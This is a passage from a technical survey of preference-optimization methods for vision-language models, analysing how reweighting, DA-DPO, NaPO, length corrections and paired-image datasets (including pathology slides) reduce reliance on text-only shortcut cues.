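Reweighting raised the eight-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on pairs from other datasets from 68.1 to 78.5 percent. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset fell from 91.4 to 90.2 percent, as we would expect if the models relied less on text cues that still work on that dataset. Shortcut-Failure Degradation, the drop in accuracy on pairs where text cues fail, shrank in all six combinations of training and test data. The versions with four and two billion parameters gained 6.8 and 6.4 points on other datasets.

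Li and colleagues also used the reward models to choose answers. InternVL2-8B generated 64 answers to each question, and GPT-4o graded the one the reward model scored highest. This test is demanding because any of the 64 answers might exploit a text-only cue. MM-Vet covers a range of skills, including recognition and reading text in images, and MMHal-V is MMHal-Bench with the image shown to the judge.

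| Reward model | MM-Vet | LLaVA-in-the-wild | MMHal-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no selection) | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback, standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| VLFeedback, reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID, standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| POVID, reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V, standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| RLHF-V, reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Choosing answers with the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the MM-Vet score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Reweighting helped in all nine comparisons, but the choice of dataset often mattered more. On MM-Vet and LLaVA-in-the-wild, the standard model trained on VLFeedback beat the reweighted models trained on the other two datasets.

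These results are all for reward models, and Li and colleagues did not test the weighting in DPO. Developers could apply the formula to DPO by training a second policy without images and computing both losses from implicit rewards. Because DPO often makes several passes over the data, they would need to keep the text-only policy from memorizing pairs, for instance by weighting each pair with a policy trained on a different part of the dataset. *AdaViP* (2025) adapts a DPO loss for vision-language models, but it uses relative rewards to balance comparisons between answers against comparisons between images, and those rewards don't isolate what text alone can decide.

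### DA-DPO: weighting by difficulty

In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) weight pairs in DPO itself. They argue that models overfit to pairs whose answers differ obviously and learn too little from harder ones. They estimate how easy a pair is from two gaps between the preferred and rejected answers: the difference in how well they match the image according to CLIP, and the difference in their log probability under LLaVA-1.5-7B, given the image and question.

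They convert each gap to a value between 0 and 1 according to where it falls among the gaps in the dataset, then take a weighted average of the two values, with more weight on the model that ranks the training pairs more accurately. Adding 1 gives a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest. The loss becomes $-\log\sigma(\hat\beta M)$, where $M$ is the ordinary DPO margin, so the gradient weight is $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta M)$.

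At the start of training, this makes the easiest pair count twice as much as the hardest, the opposite of what the method's description suggests. The easiest pair's weight drops below the hardest pair's only when the margins pass about 0.9. At a margin of 3, the easiest pair has a weight of 0.005, compared with 0.047 for the hardest. DA-DPO therefore limits how far training separates the two answers in an easy pair, but it doesn't reduce the pair's early influence.

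Neither gap detects text-only cues. A large CLIP gap means the preferred answer clearly matches the image better, and such a pair might be what the model needs to learn to use images. The log-probability gap depends on both the text and the image. Suppose the rejected answer has an extra clause of ten tokens, each with a log probability of −1. The clause widens the gap by 10 nats, so the pair looks easier. If the clause is in the preferred answer instead, it narrows the gap by 10 nats and the pair looks harder, although a length cue could decide both pairs equally well. Running the same model without the image would isolate the effect of the text, but if the model hasn't been trained on the dataset, its log probabilities still wouldn't reflect the cues specific to that dataset.

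Qiu and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on 180,000 pairs from BPO, a dataset whose rejected answers come from weakened images and from errors inserted by a language model. They compared the resulting model with the released model that BPO's developers had trained with plain DPO.

| Model | AMBER hallucination rate | AMBER coverage | POPE (F1) | GQA | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4% | 51.0% | 85.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 |
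| DPO | 35.7% | 58.4% | 84.3 | 45.3 | 57.8 |
| DA-DPO | 28.0% | 57.4% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 64.8 |

Plain DPO sharply lowered scores on GQA and SEED-Bench, which test general visual ability. DA-DPO avoided most of this drop, and the model trained with it hallucinated less. But DA-DPO also keeps the whole policy closer to the reference model, because $\hat\beta$ averages about 1.5. Qiu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2, so a plain DPO run at 0.3 would show how much of the benefit comes from the larger average $\beta$ alone.

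They also divided BPO into quarters by each gap and trained a separate model on each quarter with plain DPO. With the CLIP gap, the response-level score on Object HalBench, where lower is better, rose steadily from 41.3 for the quarter with the smallest gaps to 52.7 for the one with the largest. Training on the easiest pairs therefore helped least. With the log-probability gap, there was no clear trend. Removing the easy pairs altogether gave inconsistent results, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to the loss of useful data.

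### NaPO: modality bias and label noise

In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) add new rejected answers to the RLAIF-V dataset and change the loss to cope with errors among them. To generate these answers, they have LLaVA-1.5-7B answer each question twice, once with the image masked and once with the text masked. If the masked image shows a polar bear, for example, the model might answer that the bear is brown. Training against this answer should teach the model not to rely on what bears usually look like.

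Sometimes the answer without the image is right by luck, and labelling it as rejected is then a mistake. For the added answers, NaPO replaces the DPO loss with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(M)^q}{q}, \qquad 0 < q \le 1.$$

As $q$ approaches zero, this loss approaches the DPO loss, and at $q = 1$ it equals $1-\sigma(M)$. A pair's gradient weight is $\sigma(M)^q$ times its weight in DPO. At $q = 0.5$, a pair with a margin of −3 has a weight of 0.21, compared with 0.95 in DPO. This is less than the 0.35 for a pair with a margin of zero.

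This protects the model from wrong labels, but it can also preserve a shortcut. If a model has learned to prefer short answers, the pairs that contradict this preference have negative margins, and in DPO their large gradients counteract it. NaPO can't distinguish these pairs from mislabeled ones.

NaPO sets $q$ from the average margin in each batch, so batches with smaller margins get more protection against noise. Separate weights favour whichever kind of rejected answer has the larger margin. Zhang, Tang and colleagues chose these rules after labelling 100 examples by hand and finding that mislabelled ones tended to have smaller margins. Since a text-only cue also enlarges the margin, the rules tend to favour pairs that text can decide. Unlike DA-DPO, which restrains easy pairs, NaPO favours them, but neither method distinguishes pairs made easy by the image from those made easy by the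 text.

The added answers may still help, because they target what the model would output without the image. On VLind-Bench, which measures reliance on language priors, DPO on the original RLAIF-V pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 0 to 25.4. With the extra rejected answers, the score was 32.2 under the DPO loss and 44.0 under the full method. The response-level scores on Object HalBench for the same three runs were 32.0, 29.0 and 25.7. The VLind-Bench gain over DPO was smaller for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 21.2 with DPO and 25.1 with the full method.

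However, the added answers could introduce a new text-only cue. If the lucky answers lose influence, the usual answer is wrong in most of the pairs that still influence training, and a model could lower its loss by rejecting "brown" for every bear. Adding ordinary pictures of brown bears, with "brown" as the preferred answer, would prevent this.

### Length corrections for DPO

Work on text-only models offers simpler corrections when the cue is length. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract a penalty of $\alpha|y|$ from the reward in the objective behind DPO, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives

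$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(M + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big).$$

The added term accounts for part of a preference for long answers, so training puts less pressure on the policy to learn it. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a gradient weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50 if its preferred answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter.

In a dialogue dataset, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet plain DPO about doubled the length of a small language model's answers. The length term kept answers much closer to their original length. Park and colleagues also compared models that wrote answers of similar length. With GPT-4 as the judge, those trained with the term had win rates nearly 20 percent higher on dialogue and 15 percent higher on summaries.

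The right sign for $\alpha$ depends on the dataset. In POVID, rejected answers are usually longer, so developers would need a negative $\alpha$. A positive value would give more weight to the pairs that already reward brevity.

*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) identifies a different problem, in the loss itself. An answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens. If every token in both answers has gained 0.1 nats, a preferred answer of 100 tokens has gained 10 nats and a rejected one of 50 tokens only 5, so length alone creates a margin. The paper's method, SamPO, randomly selects as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has and sums only those, so both sums in this example are 5 nats.

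Lu and colleagues report improvements of 5 to 12 percent over DPO across three language models. They considered averaging over tokens, as RLHF-V does, but chose sampling because it preserves the variation between tokens. A drawback for hallucination is that if the preferred answer has 20 tokens and the rejected one 10, sampling drops the word "four" from the preferred answer's reward half the time. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changes how the loss computes an answer's likelihood and reports outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter.

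None of these corrections addresses authorship, unnecessary detail or implausible errors. Li and colleagues' test on length-matched pairs suggests that most text-only cues would remain after the corrections.

Park and colleagues note that their derivation works for other penalties too. Developers could replace $\alpha|y|$ with the score of a text-only reward model, which would extend the correction to every cue that model had learned. A pair would start with a gradient weight of 0.05 if the reward model assigned 95 percent probability to the correct ranking, and 0.95 if it assigned 95 percent to the wrong one. The policy might also learn less legitimate knowledge, such as that bananas are usually yellow. Experiments would have to show whether the benefits outweigh this loss.

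### The same answers with two images

A balanced dataset avoids the need to know the cues. Take a picture of four planes and a picture of six, with the same question and the same two answers, "There are four planes" and "There are six planes". The first answer is preferred for one picture and the second for the other. A model that ignores images must give the first answer the same lead, $s$, in both cases. Its margin is therefore $s$ on one pair and $-s$ on the other, and its average loss is

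$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log(1+e^{-s})+\log(1+e^{s})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\big(2+e^{s}+e^{-s}\big) \ge \log 2.$$

The inequality holds because $e^s + e^{-s}$ is never less than 2. The loss is lowest at $s = 0$, where it equals 0.693, its value before training. A text preference of $s = 3$ would raise it to 1.55. The argument applies to length, authorship, plausibility and any other property of the text, including ones that nobody has noticed.

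If the first answer is right for a share $p$ of the pictures, the lowest loss a model can reach from text alone is $-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$. At $p=0.95$ this loss is only 0.199, so an uneven split brings back the incentive to rely on text alone.

In DPO, $s$ measures the change from the reference model. Balanced pairs therefore discourage the policy from changing its text-based preferences, but don't remove the ones it already had. Balancing also leaves shortcuts within the images. If all the pictures of six planes came from air shows, the model could recognize the crowd instead of counting the planes.

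### Paired slides in pathology

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues built such a dataset from whole-slide pathology images because DPO can reward a model for learning which finding is usual. For a question such as whether necrosis is present, they pair slides from two patients with opposite answers in their pathology reports. The slides must show the same type of cancer and come from the same hospital or other source site. Otherwise the model could use differences in staining between sites, since a simple classifier can identify the site from a slide's features.

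Their loss, Pair-DPO, compares one answer across two slides. Let $A$ be the slide with necrosis and $B$ the one without, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the correct answers, and let $r$ be the log-ratio reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y_A|A)-r(y_A|B)]\big)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma\big(\beta[r(y_B|B)-r(y_B|A)]\big).$$

In Pair-DPO, as in MDPO's comparison of images, any reward based only on text cancels, which leaves the loss at $\log 2$. The model is therefore neither rewarded nor penalized for knowing that necrosis is rare. Comparing the two answers on each slide separately would instead use the same four rewards to give margins of $s$ and $-s$, which cancel only when both slides count equally. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* uses symmetric comparisons of this kind.

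The table compares runs of 2,000 steps from the same starting model. Evidence-weighted accuracy is accuracy with the slide, multiplied by the share of blank-input errors that the slide removes. Sensitivity measures how much answer probabilities change between paired slides, on a scale from 0 to 2. Direction is the share of changed answers that change the right way, where chance is 50 percent.

| Training | Evidence-weighted accuracy | Sensitivity | Direction |
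|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.70 | 0.072 | 59.1% |
| Correct answers only | 12.55 | 0.084 | 60.5% |
| With edited slides | 13.94 | 0.090 | 60.7% |
| With paired slides (Pair-DPO) | 15.29 | 0.108 | 65.5% |

The gain in sensitivity over training on correct answers alone is statistically clear, but the confidence intervals for evidence-weighted accuracy overlap. Sensitivity remained low, so the model often gave nearly the same answer to both slides, perhaps partly because a report describes the whole specimen and a slide shows only one section of it. With Pair-DPO, accuracy was 9.6 points higher with the slide (67.4 percent) than without it (57.8 percent).

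The edited slides in the third row follow MDPO's approach and lack the tiles that show the disease. Training on these comparisons alone lowered sensitivity to 0.067, whereas training only on real paired slides raised it to 0.190. The researchers suggest that the model learned to recognize the missing tiles instead of the disease.

The method also worked on ordinary photographs. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained eight vision-language models on 1,886 pairs from NaturalBench, where one question has different answers for two images, and tested them on images they had not trained on. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers raised group accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and Pair-DPO added another 0.1 to 4.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from the balanced data. This fits the derivation, since supervised training can't learn the answers to balanced questions from text either. For LLaVA-1.5-7B,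 group accuracy rose from 8.4 to 18.4 percent with fine-tuning and to 21.0 percent with Pair-DPO. A symmetric comparison of answers gave 18.3 percent.

### Finding suitable second images

A second image must make the rejected answer true, not just look similar to the first. In the NaturalBench experiments, using a retrieved similar image as the contrast gave lower group accuracy than supervised fine-tuning in seven of the eight models. Suitable images are easier to find in pathology because reports record the same standard findings for many patients. There, a tenth of the pairs was enough to beat training without pairs, but sensitivity was still rising when the researchers had used them all.

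Developers may not have to balance every pair. Suppose a cue is right in 95 percent of a dataset's pairs, and developers replace half the pairs with balanced ones, where the cue is right half the time. The cue is then right in 72.5 percent of all pairs. By the earlier formula, the average gradient weight left after the model learns the cue rises from 0.095 to 0.40, which is four-fifths of the initial weight. This works only if the model can't tell from the text which pairs are balanced.

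That condition is hard to meet when a dataset mixes short questions with long descriptions. For a short answer, such as "six planes" or "a blue bus", developers can search annotated photographs for one that matches. A false description of a street may get the bus, the weather and the number of people wrong at once, so there may be no photograph that matches it. If developers balance only the short questions, the model can learn to use a text cue only when the question asks for a description, where the cue still works.
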